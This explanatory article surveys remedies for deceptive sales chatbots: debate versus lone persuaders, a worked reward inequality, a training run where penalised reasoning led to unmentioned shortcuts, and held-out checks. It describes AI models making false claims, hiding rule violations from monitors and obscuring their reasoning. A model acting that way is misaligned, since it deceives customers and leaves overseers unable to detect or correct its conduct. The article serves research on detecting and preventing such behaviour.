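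The researchers gave participants their requirements, and a required feature is unusually easy to check. The laptop owner's new machine would work exactly as promised, so the simulation could show that the purchase was unnecessary only by revealing how well a $90 battery would have worked. Similarly, people who bought nothing did not learn anything afterwards, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase might keep its high rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences will need simulations that adapt to each case.

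### Two persuaders on opposite sides

Debate keeps the reward for persuasion but gives the chatbot an opponent. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The judge could not read the story. In a debate, two models that could read it argued for different answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The models could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified or not.

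| Judge | No help | One persuader | Two opposed persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |
| AI models | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly through best-of-n selection, in which a model picked the argument it predicted the judge would prefer. More persuasive debaters led AI judges to more correct answers, but more persuasive consultants, who argued with no opponent to reply, led them to fewer. Selection helped both sides of a debate, but it helped the debater with the correct answer more. Among consultants, it helped those with the wrong answer more.

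An ordinary sales chatbot is a lone consultant, since the customer hears only one side and the shop has assigned the answer. A later experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), suggests that truth gives a lone persuader little advantage when the listener is unsure. AI models argued for true or false claims, and both were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims did relatively worse only when people were already confident of the truth. People were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers. Someone asking a shop which laptop to buy is probably unsure too.

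The benefits of debate would carry over to sales only if several conditions held. Someone must argue for the option that the seller would rather leave out, with equal skill and information. Two chatbots debating which of two new laptops to buy would never mention replacing the battery in the customer's old one. The judge must also be able to check the evidence, for example with a tool that compares claims with the stock list. Finally, the question must be one that evidence can settle, such as whether a battery is worn out, rather than which colour suits the customer.

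A developer could run debates during training, let a rater pick the winner, and use those verdicts to reward the chatbot's advice, so customers would not have to read the debates. Khan and colleagues did not test this, since they selected among arguments and trained no model on the judges' verdicts. The method would also be expensive. Their human judges spent more than a thousand hours on the task, even with transcripts limited to 900 words.

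### When a penalty teaches concealment

A chatbot can avoid a penalty by behaving better or by making its bad behaviour harder to detect, and training favours whichever reduces its reward less. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses this incentive for AI agents that earn a reward for completing a task and lose some of it when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. Breaking the rules can be the better strategy whenever the expected reward after penalties is higher.

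In a simple version, breaking a rule is worthwhile if:

g > λ(q − f)

Honesty earns more reward on average when g < λ(q − f), where g is the extra reward from a violation, λ is the size of the penalty, q is the share of violations the monitor detects, and f is the share of honest replies it wrongly flags. Suppose a false claim about stock adds 0.2 to the reward, λ is 0.3, q is 90% and f is 5%. The right-hand side is then 0.255, so honesty earns more. If the chatbot learns a vaguer wording that the monitor catches only 20% of the time, the right-hand side falls to 0.045, and lying earns more. The penalty would then have to exceed 1.33 for honesty to earn more again, and every wrongly flagged honest reply would also lose that much reward.

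The share of conversations the monitor flags could fall even as the chatbot makes false claims more often. If the chatbot made false claims in 50% of conversations at first, the monitor would flag 47.5% of all conversations. If it later made vaguer false claims in 80%, the monitor would flag only 17%. Baum argues that a better monitor helps, but that further training can also make the agent better at evading it. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained responded to filtering in much the same way.

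Google has described a real case. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the company's safety work on its latest model, and the full report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers a small training run that was not part of any production model. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

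| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts | −61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | +26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who tracked only the model's open discussion of shortcuts would have seen a 61% improvement. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably made it mention them less.

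Leaving a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), out of the scoring may not be enough to keep it honest. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments in which penalising a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. A penalty on a sales pitch, such as the one Wei and colleagues imposed, could likewise remove signs of deception from the reasoning, so developers should not treat their absence as proof that the pitch is honest.

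Penalizing a model's reasoning does not seem to make concealment inevitable. OpenAI accidentally scored its models' reasoning during training and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well the reasoning can be monitored, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review adds that Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for three models. How much concealment a penalty teaches probably depends on how often it applies and how much reward is at stake.

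A developer can look for hidden violations by keeping one check out of training. This could be a different AI judge, or people who compare a sample of conversations with the stock list. If violations fall by the training judge's count but not by the independent check's, the chatbot has learned to avoid detection by the training judge. The independent check stays useful only while nobody trains on its results or repeatedly uses them to choose model versions.

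### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can fix | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and clean examples | Written rules and conversations that follow them | Conduct at the start of training | Misaligned tactics return as the reward rises |
| Penalties | A judge that can compare claims with the facts | Tactics the judge recognises, especially pressure | An independent check finds violations that the training judge missed |
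| Fabrication detection | Labelled true and false claims | The model's ability to check a claim | Accuracy improves on the test but conduct stays the same |
| Reward for accurate beliefs | A list of relevant facts and a measure of what listeners believe | False impressions, including those built from true statements | Users know the listed facts but choose badly because of one left off the list |
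| Simulated consequences | A simulator with reliable data on products and needs | Promises that the product cannot keep | Real buyers regret more purchases than the simulation predicted |
| Opposed persuaders | Two equally able models, checkable evidence and a patient judge | One-sided arguments on factual questions | Judges become less accurate on questions with known answers |

A shop could try any of these approaches because it has records of its stock, prices and product features. For a general-purpose chatbot, instructions are easy to write, but there is often no record to check whether a user's impression is accurate. A shop's records also describe only what it sells, so a developer who wanted to protect the laptop owner would have to add the $90 battery to them.
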